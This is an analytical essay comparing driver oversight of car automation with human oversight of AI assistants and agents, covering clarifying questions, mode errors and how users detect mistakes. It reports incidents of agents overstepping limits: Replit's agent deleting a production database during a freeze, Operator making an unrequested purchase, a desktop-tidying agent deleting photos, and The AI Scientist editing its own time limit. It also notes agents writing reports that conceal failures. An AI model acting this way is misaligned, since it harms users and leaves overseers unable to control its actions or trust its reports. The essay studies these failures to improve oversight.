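Anthropic takes the fact that Claude asks questions more often on complex tasks as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong times. That warning deserves at least as much weight as the finding, because complex tasks involve more choices, and an agent that asked about a fixed share of its choices would also ask more often on them. A better test would have Claude continue without an answer where it would have stopped, and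 compare how often the work went wrong at those points and at others.

### Clarifying questions can make people check less

A clarifying question can prevent an error by giving the system information it lacked. But it may also convince users that the system has understood them, so they check the result less carefully. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people who used an assistant for everyday decisions such as renting a flat or choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a requirement shown on the screen. For example, one requirement was that the lock be in place within a week. The assistant asked whether the user wanted to install it themselves and followed that preference, but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

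| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. Their general trust in the assistant did not change significantly, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the change in their reliance.

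Some of the difference in acceptance may have been reasonable. When the assistant asked no questions, it chose between the possible preferences at random, so people had more reason to request changes unrelated to the error. They also described the error in their requests for 38 per cent of faulty answers when the assistant asked no questions and 30 per cent when it did, which is not a significant difference.

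The results within the group that answered questions are more worrying. When the error was in a part the assistant had asked about, people accepted 60 per cent of faulty answers and named the error in 23 per cent of cases. When it was elsewhere, they accepted 43 per cent and named the error in 37 per cent. A question about installing the lock seems to have made people less likely to notice that the lock would arrive too late, even though they had just thought about installation.

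This doesn't mean that assistants should stop asking questions. All the faulty answers in the experiment contained a planted error, whereas in real use a good question should make errors rarer. If people accept 52 per cent of faulty answers after questions and 39 per cent without them, the questions must cut the number of faulty answers by at least about a quarter, or people will accept more errors than before. A question about a real ambiguity could easily do that, but one asked mainly to make the assistant appear attentive probably couldn't.

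### Most agents can wait

The driving evidence on reaction time mostly doesn't apply to agents. A coding agent, unlike a car on a motorway, can stop and wait overnight for its user to respond. A slow answer usually makes no difference to safety, but it can waste time. If an agent stops to ask a question just after its user has gone to bed, it does nothing until morning.

The user needs time to rebuild context, perhaps more than a driver who can look up at the road. Someone who returns to an agent after 45 minutes may find a question about an unfamiliar file, which the agent created to fix a problem they didn't know about. "Allow this command?" is then about as informative as a warning that only tells the driver to take over. Neither Anthropic's data nor Zheng and colleagues' experiment measures how long people need to catch up.

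The driving studies offer some guidance on what to put in the request. Drivers benefited more from seeing which manoeuvres were open to them than from having the obstacle pointed out. An agent could state what it was trying to do, what got in the way, which options remain and which of them it can undo. The agent's user has time to read this, though a driver may not. If the agent also recommends an option, it should give the reason, because users may follow the recommendation as closely as drivers followed the green path.

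An agent has to ask before it takes an irreversible action, such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting files that have no backup, because waiting afterwards won't undo it. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents on its public platform, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. But if irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55 per cent chance of taking at least one. In practice they are probably concentrated in jobs like customer service, where an agent may send many messages that it can't take back.

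Live tasks are the other exception. An agent may do harm by pausing while it is trading shares, restoring a crashed website or talking to a customer on the phone. Stopping halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may also do harm, much as a robotaxi is still in danger if it stops in the middle of a junction. For live tasks, the time budget matters again, and so do the lessons about sound, early warning and keeping people prepared. The agent also needs a safe default in case nobody answers. Where possible, it should ask before starting a step that it can't safely leave half finished.

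### When asking is worth the interruption

Whether an agent should ask depends on four quantities: the chance p that it is about to make an error, the chance h that the user would catch the error if asked, the loss L if the error goes through, and the cost c of asking. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − h) × L, but the user pays c. So the agent should ask if

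p × h × L > c.

Suppose an agent is about to merge two customer lists, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it has misunderstood which list is up to date. Repairing the mistake would take 60 minutes, while reading and answering the agent's question takes two. If the user always catches the mistake when asked, asking saves an average of 0.05 × 1 × 60 = 3 minutes of repair time, so it is worthwhile. If the user catches it only half the time, asking saves 1.5 minutes, and the agent should go ahead without asking. The time saved equals the time spent when the user catches the mistake two-thirds of the time (h = 2/3).

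The testers who refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands were far below that. At their value of h, asking would save about 25 seconds but take two minutes. If users approve so habitually that h is close to zero, asking does little except make them responsible for the result.

An unnecessary prompt can do more harm than wasting the seconds it takes to dismiss, because it may make users less likely to catch errors at later prompts. Without counting this effect, the rule would seem to favour asking all the time when users approve by habit, since a prompt that saves 25 seconds might take them three seconds to answer instead of two minutes. Suppose an action has a 5 per cent chance of an error that would lose the user ten hours. With the h of 17 per cent that testers had early in a session, asking saves 5.1 minutes on average, well over the two minutes that a proper answer takes. With the h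 of 5 per cent that they had after 50 prompts, it saves 1.5 minutes. If the earlier prompts caused that decline, they are the reason this question is no longer worth asking.

The rule also shows why discrimination matters more to an agent than an accurate average. Suppose a job has 20 steps with an average error rate of 5 per cent, and each error wastes 60 minutes. An agent that assigns 5 per cent to every step has to ask at all of them or none. If it could tell that four steps each carry a 20 per cent risk and the other sixteen 1.25 per cent, it would ask only at the four riskier steps.

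| | Net time saved if h = 1 | Net time saved if h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask at all 20 steps | 20 minutes | −10 minutes |
| Ask at the four riskiest steps | 40 minutes | 16 minutes |

The selective agent does better even with an inattentive user, and its user is less likely to become inattentive because the agent asks only four questions. The example assumes that the user never stops a correct action. People sometimes do, just as they rejected right answers that carried a hedge, and the time this wastes should count against asking.

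For a car, L includes people's lives, so a takeover request is worthwhile even when the chance of failure is small. In a car, h depends largely on how many seconds the driver has to respond, and better sensors can raise h by giving earlier warning. For an agent that can wait, h depends on whether the user reads the question and can judge the answer. Asking less often and asking about a plan before the work begins should both raise h. For the few actions with a very large L, such as deleting a company's database, a designer could make users less likely to approve out of habit, for example by having them type the database's name.

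## Knowing which mode the system is in

Users can misread a confidence display or a warning if they are wrong about what the system is doing. A reassuring light on the instrument panel does not help a driver who believes the car is steering when it is only controlling its speed. Pilots were making this kind of mistake decades ago, and road studies have since found that drivers make it too. AI assistants and agents also have modes, and there are documented cases of users misjudging them.

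### Mode errors in the cockpit

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the system's current mode. *A systematic review of mode awareness measurements for automated driving* distinguishes it from mode confusion, which is a mistaken belief about the current mode. A driver who wrongly thinks the car is steering has mode confusion, but makes a mode error only if they let go of the wheel.

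The first research on mode errors dealt with simple devices such as word processors, which changed mode only when the user did something. In a 1995 paper on airline cockpits, Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued that automation had made the problem harder. An autopilot can also change mode without a command from the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude. Pilots can then make an error by doing nothing, because they don't know they need to step in.

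In 1990 an airliner crashed short of the runway at Bangalore after the crew missed a mode change. The pilot had selected a lower altitude, a routine action, but because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, the selection also switched the automation to a mode called "open descent". The engines went to idle, the automation did not apply the programmed altitude limits, and the aircraft descended steeply to maintain its speed. The crew noticed ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling.

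In one of Sarter and Woods's simulator studies, 20 airline pilots had to abort a take-off. Sixty-five per cent did not realise that the automation was controlling the thrust, so they didn't switch it off. Another 15 per cent could describe the active modes correctly afterwards but had not used that knowledge during the abort. A pilot can evidently pass a test on the modes and still make a mode error under pressure.

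### When the steering drops out and the speed control stays on

In partial automation, speed control and steering can stop separately. In the car used in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025), lane keeping stopped when the car could not detect the lane markings, but speed control continued. The car would still slow down for traffic, so it would seem to be driving itself. On a straight road, several seconds might pass before the car drifted far enough for the driver to notice.

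Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study*, observed 21 drivers using a partially automated car on a public highway. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Dutch research organisation TNO, identifies the car as a Tesla Model S. Several times, drivers in the study believed the car was handling both speed and steering when it was handling only speed, or nothing at all. One driver noticed that he had to steer although his foot was off the accelerator, and only then saw that the blue automation symbol was missing from the dashboard.

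Like that driver, drivers typically learned the mode from the car's behaviour before they learned it from the display. Others learned it from the researchers. But the car's behaviour can also mislead drivers. Van der Ploeg and colleagues give the example of a car that slows on a hill, where the driver may think adaptive cruise control has detected traffic ahead.

Experts make these mistakes too. Mica Endsley, the former US Air Force chief scientist, recorded her experience of driving a Model S for six months, and mode confusion was her most frequent problem. The lever for cruise control and automatic steering was directly below the turn signal lever, so the car sometimes sped up when she meant to change lanes. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea?* (Banks et al., 2018) also reports mode errors in a road study of the same model. Van der Ploeg and colleagues note that these drivers were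 alert and motivated to stay in control, so inattention does not fully explain the errors. None of the confusion in the three Tesla studies led to a hazard, though researchers or observers were often there to help.

Drivers report little difficulty knowing which mode the car is in. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, a survey by Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, asked users of such cars whether they always knew when partial automation was on, and their answers averaged 4.42 out of 5. These users may have had more practice than the drivers in the road studies. But a driver who wrongly believes the car is steering feels just as sure of the mode as one who is right, so a survey like this can't detect the error.

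Some owners don't know which functions their car has. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 American owners of cars that came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. Of these, 17.1 per cent wrongly said that their car lacked adaptive cruise control, and 29.4 per cent said that it lacked lane keeping. Because every car had both functions, the survey could not detect the more dangerous mistake of believing that a car has a function it lacks.

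### When one car has two levels of automation

Kim and colleagues tested 16 drivers, all regular users of adaptive cruise control, on a public road in Gothenburg. Their Volvo offered manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3, but a person hidden in the back seat with a second set of controls simulated the Level 3 automation. Each driver used Level 3 for about eight minutes in each direction. They learned beforehand that they had to supervise Level 2 but could let go of the wheel in Level 3.

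| What drivers did | Times observed | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off Level 2 by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Tried to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 4 or 15 |
| Took their hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Were unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 |

(The paper gives the number of drivers who tried to start Level 3 as four in its text and 15 in its table.)

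The third row is the most worrying, but its cases may not all be mode errors. In two of the 11, drivers kept their hands hovering by the wheel, as if to test what the car would do. Others may have known that they were in Level 2 and let go anyway. Holding the wheel in Level 3 is harmless and could be a habit, although one driver who did so was still trying to work out the difference between the two systems.

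Two of the three drivers in the last row had been using Level 2 before they started Level 3, and they expected the car to return to it when Level 3 ended, but the car switched to manual driving. A driver who expected Level 2 could leave the steering and speed to a car that was controlling neither. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which drivers preferred a return to manual after a takeover request, so matching everyone's expectations may be impossible. They recommend that the car at least follow the same rule every time.

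The study had only 16 drivers and no comparison group, so it can't show whether having two levels caused the errors. *Does Shifting Between Conditionally and Partially Automated Driving Lead to a Loss of Mode Awareness?* (Feldhütter, Segler and Bengler, 2018) made that comparison. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, drivers who alternated between partial and conditional automation lost track of the mode and made more mode errors than when they had only partial automation. A car that can do more may therefore be harder to supervise, even if each function works well.

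### Measuring mode awareness and supporting it

Researchers can't measure mode awareness well with a questionnaire or reaction times alone, because a driver who knows the rules may not follow them, and a slow response to a warning may come from tiredness. Kurpiers, Biebl and colleagues (2020), in *Mode Awareness and Automated Driving*, therefore proposed measuring knowledge and behaviour together. According to van der Ploeg and colleagues, the method uses a five-part questionnaire to test what drivers understand about the systems, and gaze and driving data to show whether they act accordingly. This method takes longer than a survey, but it can separate drivers who don't know their duties from those who neglect them.

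There is less evidence on which displays help. *Development and evaluation of a human machine interface to support mode awareness* (Tinga, van Zeumeren and colleagues, 2023) sets out eight requirements based on earlier research and five studies with 146 participants. The first is that the display must show the current mode continuously. It must also show how long the mode will last, and should show the next mode when a change is near. The resulting design combined coloured light around the cabin with icons. Eighteen people who tried versions of it in virtual reality understood it well and found it undemanding, but the researchers had not yet tested it in a driving simulator or on the road.

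Adding a sound may not be enough. Kim and colleagues report that drivers in a study by Wilson and colleagues missed accidental switch-offs even though the car gave both a visual and an auditory signal. Kim and colleagues' own drivers made errors with both displays tested, each of which combined pictures and sound. When drivers tried to start Level 3 in the wrong place, the car refused without giving a reason, and some kept trying. A short explanation, such as "not available on this road", might have taught them the rule.

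Explanations before the first drive may also help. In Mohammad and colleagues' survey, owners who were both right and confident about their car's functions tended to say that they had used them, that the car gave clear feedback, or that the dealer had explained them. These are only associations, and people interested in the technology may be more likely to use it and to remember what the dealer told them.

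### The modes of assistants and agents

AI assistants and agents also work differently depending on their settings, which users may not have chosen. The main settings are as follows.

| Mode | What it changes | A mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Web search on or off | Whether the answer can draw on current pages | Taking an outdated fact as current |
| Memory on or off | Whether earlier conversations can affect the answer | Assuming that the assistant starts afresh |
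| Automatic choice of model | Which model answers | Judging one model's answer by another's record |
| Fallback to another model | Which model answers when the first one can't or may not | Not noticing a drop in quality |
| Permission level | What an agent may do without asking | Waiting for a question that never comes |

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. This resembles an autopilot changing modes without a command, because the content of the question determines which model answers, without the user choosing. A user who has learned from many good answers how far to trust the stronger model needs to know when the weaker one is answering. Any confidence label would also need testing on both models, because a label calibrated for one may be wrong for the other.

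Permission levels can change too, as they did when Anthropic began replacing Claude Code's approval prompts with an automated check. A user who had seen no prompt could assume under the old default that the agent had not changed anything yet, but under the new one it may have changed dozens of files. A user who returned after a long break and left the agent running because they expected it to stop and ask would be making a mode error by omission.

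### Cases in which users misjudged an agent

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 types of failure. Three of the types are close to mode confusion. In 261 incidents, the system went beyond what users understood they had delegated to it. In 224, people could not tell where information came from, such as whether the system had generated or retrieved it. In 38, users could not tell what the system was doing, had done or would do next. One incident can count under several types, and news reports favour dramatic failures, so the numbers don't show how common each problem is in everyday use.

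The clearest mode error involved OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. A journalist asked it to find cheap eggs nearby, presumably expecting a list, but Operator bought a dozen for about $31 and charged them to his card. Wang and colleagues point out that the request would have been safe with an agent that could only search and report.

In another case, a user asked Claude Cowork, an agent that can work with files on a computer, to tidy a desktop. The user could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. The user knew that the agent was working but not that it was deleting files. A list of the files due for deletion might have helped, but an indicator such as "working" would not have.

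Users can't always rely on what an assistant tells them about its own mode. Snapchat's My AI told a user that it had no access to their location, then named the nearest McDonald's. Settings can also mislead. ChatGPT addressed people by first names inferred from earlier conversations, even when they had switched off memory and personalisation. Those users had chosen the right setting and knew which one they had chosen, but ChatGPT's behaviour didn't match it. An indicator that only repeated the setting would have been wrong too.

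Some users also try to create a mode by typing an instruction. A company founder told Replit's coding agent to make no changes during a freeze, but the agent deleted the company's production database. Wang and colleagues argue that an instruction in a prompt is only one of several that an agent has to weigh, so it doesn't block the agent from acting. If the software had removed the agent's write access, the freeze would have been a real mode. In the conversation, "you may not change anything" looks the same whether or not the agent still has write access.

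### The same label on two kinds of answer

Suppose the assistant tells the tenant that a rent increase needs sixty days' notice and adds the label "high confidence". If the answer comes from the model's memory, the label can reflect only what was in its training data. The model may have learned the rule correctly from hundreds of pages, all written before the city changed it to ninety days. If the answer comes from a live search, the label may reflect how clearly the retrieved pages support the answer, which can still be wrong if those pages are out of date or apply to another city.

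If the model answered from memory, the tenant should therefore mainly check whether the rule has changed since the model was trained. If it searched, the tenant should mainly check whether the page is current and covers their city and lease. The tenant can't tell from the label which check to make.

Combining the two kinds of answer can also hide a difference in accuracy. The invented figures below are for 100 "high confidence" answers about rules that change often.

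| Source of the answer | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live search | 47 | 3 | 94% |
| Memory | 38 | 12 | 76% |
| All | 85 | 15 | 85% |

If the developer replaced "high confidence" with "85 per cent", the label would be perfectly calibrated over all 100 answers, but nine percentage points too low for searched answers and nine too high for answers from memory. A user who can see the source and checks only the 50 answers from memory will find 12 of the 15 errors. Checking 50 answers at random would find seven or eight.

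The display should show both the mode and the confidence level, for example "high confidence, from training data, may be out of date" or "high confidence, from the city's housing page". Neither is enough by itself. A user who knew only the mode and distrusted everything from memory would waste time looking up the boiling point of water, which the model almost certainly has right. For facts that never change, a search could even make the answer worse by returning a page with a mistake.

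A link in the answer is weak evidence that the assistant has searched. Wang and colleagues include a case in which ChatGPT invented Guardian articles and put real reporters' names on them. The label should come from the software that runs the search, not from the model, because the software has a record of whether a search took place and which pages it returned.

### How well the driving evidence transfers

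The basic lesson from driving also applies to AI assistants, because what the user should do depends on the mode. Someone who receives an answer from the assistant's memory should check whether it is current, and someone who lets an agent act freely should limit its access beforehand. Partial changes of mode are probably the most confusing. Just as a car can stop steering while still controlling its speed, an assistant can lose web access while still writing fluent, detailed answers.

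Knowing the current mode is probably harder with an assistant than with a car. The Gothenburg car had three modes, or four if speed control without lane keeping counts as one. An assistant with search on or off, memory on or off, two possible models and three permission levels has 24 combinations (2 × 2 × 2 × 3), and an update can add more overnight. Most of these differences won't matter for a given question, which is a reason to show only those that do. Tinga and colleagues similarly warn against overloading drivers with information.

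Drivers also get physical cues. The man in the Tesla felt that he was steering, but a paragraph reads the same whether the search tool is on or off. Without a fixed indicator, a reader may only be able to find out the mode by asking the assistant, and the Snapchat case shows how unreliable its answer can be.

Tinga and colleagues put an indicator of the current mode first for cars, but it would solve only part of the problem for assistants. A driver needs to know what the car is doing now, whereas a user may reread an answer from last week or paste it into a report, when the mode may have changed. One answer can also combine a figure found by search with an explanation from memory. Each claim should therefore stay labeled with its source. An agent's permissions affect what happens next, so they should always be visible on the screen.

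These recommendations are mostly inferences from driving and from individual incidents. Wang and colleagues note that nobody had systematically studied how failures in the interaction between users and an agent depend on whether users let it run or approve every step. There are also no experiments that measure how often users misjudge an assistant's mode, or whether an indicator helps.

Kurpiers and colleagues' method would suit such an experiment. Researchers could give people questions to answer with an assistant that sometimes searches the web. Some people would see a source label on each claim, others a single indicator at the top of the screen, and the rest neither. Halfway through, the researchers could hide the screen and ask where the last answer came from. They could also record which answers people checked and how many outdated ones they accepted. In a similar test for agents, researchers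 could change the permission level between tasks and ask users before each task what the agent could do without their approval.

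## How drivers and users find out that the system was wrong

People can judge a confidence display only by comparing it with what happens afterwards. A driver can often do this within seconds, because the road stays in view. Someone who reads an assistant's answer may not find out that it was wrong until much later, if at all.

### What the road teaches a driver

Drivers can check an uncertainty display by watching the road, which partial automation already requires. If a car shows high uncertainty as it enters a stretch with worn lane markings and then drifts towards the kerb, the driver sees at once that the display was right. If it stays in the middle of the lane for five kilometres, the driver has some reason to think the display too cautious. Late braking and near misses provide the same kind of evidence.

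In *The More You Know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) measured how such experiences affect trust. In their first experiment, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while a simulated car with conditional automation drove along a motorway and overtook other vehicles. They rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each manoeuvre. For 16 of them, the automation malfunctioned about halfway through. The car gave a visual and audible signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

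Among drivers who had no malfunction, trust rose from 4.88 to 5.72. In the other group, it fell from 5.69 to 5.06 after the malfunction, but rose to 5.74 after one more trouble-free manoeuvre. The first takeover request also caused a brief dip. Trust fell again after a second request at the end of the drive and did not recover, although only one more rating followed.

It is hard to say whether drivers were right to trust the car again so quickly after the malfunction. The car had failed safely and announced the problem, which could justify renewed trust. But one successful manoeuvre is weak evidence that the car won't malfunction again.

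In a second experiment, with 47 people, some drivers learned beforehand that reflections from a large white surface, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors, and they experienced a malfunction during practice. When another malfunction occurred in the main drive, their trust barely changed (5.75 to 5.67), while it fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among drivers without this preparation. The explanation may have mattered more than the practice, because drivers in the first experiment had also practised a malfunction, but without being told the reason, and their trust still fell. Hearing about the limitation did not significantly lower trust at the start, which should reassure designers who worry that such warnings will discourage people. But each group had only 11 to 13 people, so small effects could easily have gone undetected.

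Drivers also miss some of the evidence because they choose when to use the automation. In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) had 16 people drive through a simulated city with roadworks along the route. The drivers could switch the automation on and off, but did not know that it could complete the whole route without an error. In the models that the researchers fitted to each driver's behaviour, trust, perceived risk or both usually determined when the driver used the automation. A driver who takes the wheel before every set of roadworks because they look risky will never learn that the car could have handled them.

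### Long smooth runs and rare failures

Drivers see plenty of evidence about a system's ordinary performance but very little about its rare failures. In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 miles an hour and killed the other driver. The Ford was using BlueCruise, a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that the Ford's driver had relied too much on the automation.

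He had bought the car new and knew the system, and the car had covered more than 11,000 miles. Suppose he had used BlueCruise for all of them without a failure. Even if the system failed once every 3,700 miles on average, he would have about a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without one (e^(−11,000/3,700) ≈ 0.05). Driving 11,000 miles without a failure therefore can't rule out a failure rate that hardly anyone would accept, although it probably feels like ample proof that the car is safe.

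In the five seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the road for one second in total, in three glances of 0.4 seconds or less. He spent the rest looking at the central screen, which he later said he had glanced at often for directions to a charging station. The stopped car had been in a clear line of sight for about 12 seconds. A short glance is probably enough to see that his car is holding its lane, but the NTSB judged these glances too short for him to recognise the stopped car as a hazard.

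The Ford had warned him twice in the last 30 seconds before the crash to watch the road. But its monitoring system counted even a brief look ahead as attention and restarted the countdown to the next warning, so his last three glances prevented another one. The NTSB also found that overreliance was likely in a second BlueCruise crash, which killed two people in Philadelphia a week later. That driver was also impaired and speeding, so the crash is weaker evidence about complacency.

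Google ran into the problem more than a decade ago, when it let employees commute in its self-driving cars. The blog post *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026) collects press accounts, including reports of employees climbing into the back seat and test drivers dozing off. Google stopped relying on people to take over. When a Waymo taxi can't resolve a situation, it now stops in a safe place and contacts remote staff for advice.

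Knowing about complacency may not protect a driver from it. Raffi Krikorian used to run Uber's self-driving division, where his team trained drivers to intervene when a test car made a mistake. *My Self-Driving Car Crash* (Krikorian, 2026) describes his crash after three years of using Tesla's Full Self-Driving, first on motorways and then on local roads. During a turn, the steering wheel jerked one way and then the other, and the car slowed unexpectedly. He turned the wheel to take over, but the car hit a wall.

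Krikorian's memory of the crash is hazy and he doesn't know what the system was doing, so his account can't show whether the software, his own steering or a slow reaction caused it. It is better evidence of how three uneventful years had changed his driving, because he writes that he had got used to monitoring the car instead of steering it. He also cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which drivers were more than six times as likely to look at their phones after a month with adaptive cruise control, although that ratio doesn't show how much time they spent on their phones.

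Some drivers appear to stop watching the road. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos of people who seemed to be asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them from 2026. We can't tell from the videos how common this is, because some may be staged and people rarely film drivers who are paying attention.

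### Errors in an assistant's answers can stay hidden

A driver can compare the display with the lane markings, but someone reading an assistant's answer has nothing similar to check it against, and a false sentence looks the same as a true one. If the assistant tells a tenant that the notice period for a rent increase is sixty days when it is ninety, the tenant may start paying the higher rent a month early and never learn that they could have refused. Because they never found the error, they will remember the assistant as helpful the next time they have a legal question.

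Some tasks give users better feedback. A program may crash when the user runs it, and wrong directions lead to the wrong street. But a program that runs can still calculate the wrong figure, and users never get this kind of feedback on most summaries, explanations and advice.

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how users responded to 489,283 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. The answers came from two collections of real conversations that ended in 2025, and a language model labelled the user's next message after each one. In 368,644 cases, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that they could have checked. Users asked for support, as in "What is your source?", or disputed the answer in 28.7 per cent of these cases, and carried on without doing either in the rest.

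The true rate of checking could be higher, because the records don't include clicks on sources or web searches. Someone who verified an answer in another tab and then carried on counts as accepting it. People who check may also have nothing further to say.

Some of what the researchers counted as checking would not reveal an error. For example, when a user asks "Are you sure?", the reply comes from the same system that gave the answer. The records also don't show whether the users who disputed an answer were right.

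The final answer in a conversation is missing from the data because no message follows it. If each of the 98,007 conversations ended with an answer, the study left out about one in six answers. These may be the most important ones, since they include the answers that people ended up using. The labels are also uncertain. One human reviewer agreed with 89 per cent of the "checking" labels and 92 per cent of the "challenging" labels in a sample, but nobody measured how many such messages the language model missed.

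Users often had little to check an answer against. By Biswas and Lin's count, 31.9 per cent of the answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33 per cent contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because a small audit confirmed only about two-thirds of the cases. The second could be too low, because the saved conversations may have lost some links. After correcting for the audit, answers that invoked an authority were still about 16 times as common as answers with a web address.

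Expressions of uncertainty had a small effect, raising the ratio of checking to accepting by about 10 per cent after adjusting for topic, length and model. The effect seemed larger in the controlled experiments, but researchers there could also count web searches as checking.

If finding an error made people more careful, we would expect them to question more answers later in the same conversation. People who had just questioned an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one, but mostly because some conversations involve more questioning throughout. Within conversations, the estimates ranged from 2.9 points less likely to 7.6 points more likely, depending on the method, so there is little sign that questioning one answer makes people much more careful. This is only indirect evidence about learning, because a user who questions an answer has not necessarily found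 an error.

Heavy questioning was more common in conversations that began with a request for technical help than in those about writing. Among longer conversations, 14.0 per cent of the technical ones were in the tenth with the most questioning, compared with 5.2 per cent of the writing ones. This may be because users can learn from an error message that something is wrong, but get no such signal when a paragraph is weak.

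### An agent leaves a record that somebody has to read

An agent's work leaves traces, including logs, test results and changed files, so its user has a better chance of finding an error than someone reading an assistant's answer. But reading those traces takes time. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a team of five agents that had to find the westernmost and easternmost birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a user would spend half an hour reading the log to verify one short answer.

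Passi and Singh divide oversight into steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it works and auditing it afterwards. Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows why an audit has to cover more than the result. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those figures, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the result passed the laboratory's test. The scientists discovered the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. Anyone who checked only the result would have counted it as a success and trusted the agent more the next time.

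Users have to monitor an agent while it is still acting, so they have even less time to read. Passi and Singh recommend showing only the few cues that matter for the task. The lead researcher in the fly laboratory used a simple plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines rise and fall together, the analysis has already gone wrong.

A user can check this plot about as quickly as a driver glances at the lane, and can miss errors in the same way. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that passes data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot would still look normal.

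Users have less to monitor if they restrict an agent in advance, for example by giving it access to only one folder. But they may not know which restrictions they need until something has gone wrong. When Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist, a system for automating research, it set a time limit on experiments. Some ran over, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A developer who has seen this can put the limit where the system can't edit it, but might not have thought to do so beforehand.

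Experienced developers take shortcuts to avoid reading everything. Mitchell and colleagues describe developers who treat the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Relying on tests would not have caught the fruit-fly agent. Relying on the agent's own summary isn't safe either, because agents sometimes produce reports that conceal failures.

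Practice may even make people worse at finding errors. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI weakens the skills people need to oversee it, such as critical thinking and the ability to spot something abnormal. Much of their evidence comes from other uses of automation, including essay writing, so it is unclear how quickly these skills decline in people who supervise agents. They also warn of a feedback loop in training. If developers train new models on approvals from users who no longer read what they approve, the models could learn to produce work that merely looks right.

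### How many answers a user would have to check

Even a careful user would struggle to learn whether a confidence display is accurate. Suppose an assistant labels some answers "95 per cent" but gets only 90 per cent of them right. A user who checks 20 of these answers would find two errors on average, compared with one if the label were accurate. But chance can easily hide this difference. The user has a 12 per cent chance of finding no errors, and even if the label were accurate, they would find two or more errors 26 per cent of the time.

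To work out how many checks are enough, we can allow a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting an accurate label and require an 80 per cent chance of detecting the inaccurate one. The usual approximation is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where p₀ is the error rate that the label implies and p₁ is the real one. With p₀ at 0.05 and p₁ at 0.10, n is about 150. A user who checks one answer in 50 would need to receive about 7,500 answers with that label. At 20 a day, this would take just over a year, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

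| Error rate implied by the label | Real error rate | Checks needed | Answers needed if the user checks one in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | about 22 | about 1,100 |
| 5% | 10% | about 150 | about 7,500 |
| 1% | 2% | about 800 | about 40,000 |

A keen user could discover that a confidence label is badly wrong, but not that the error rate is twice what it should be. Checking a label also gets harder as the assistant improves, because errors become rarer. Drivers have the same difficulty with rare failures, even though they see the road all the time.

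These figures assume that users choose which answers to check at random and that every check is correct. In practice, people are more likely to check answers that look suspicious, which makes the assistant seem less reliable than it is. Someone who checks only low-confidence answers learns nothing about the high-confidence answers they accept unchecked.

Imperfect checks are a worse problem. If the real error rate is 10 per cent and the user's checks catch half the errors, the user will find errors in 5 per cent of the answers, which is the rate the label implies. More checks of the same quality would only make the user more certain that the label is right.

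The arithmetic implies that most users can't learn from their own experience whether a confidence display is accurate, but the experiments on assistants described so far were too short to show what users learn over months. People may also pick up some patterns faster than the calculation suggests, such as that an assistant often invents citations.

### Checking on the user's behalf

If users can't gather enough evidence alone, somebody else has to do it for them. A developer can test thousands of answers and publish the share that were right at each level of confidence. These results would be most useful if the test questions were like the user's own.

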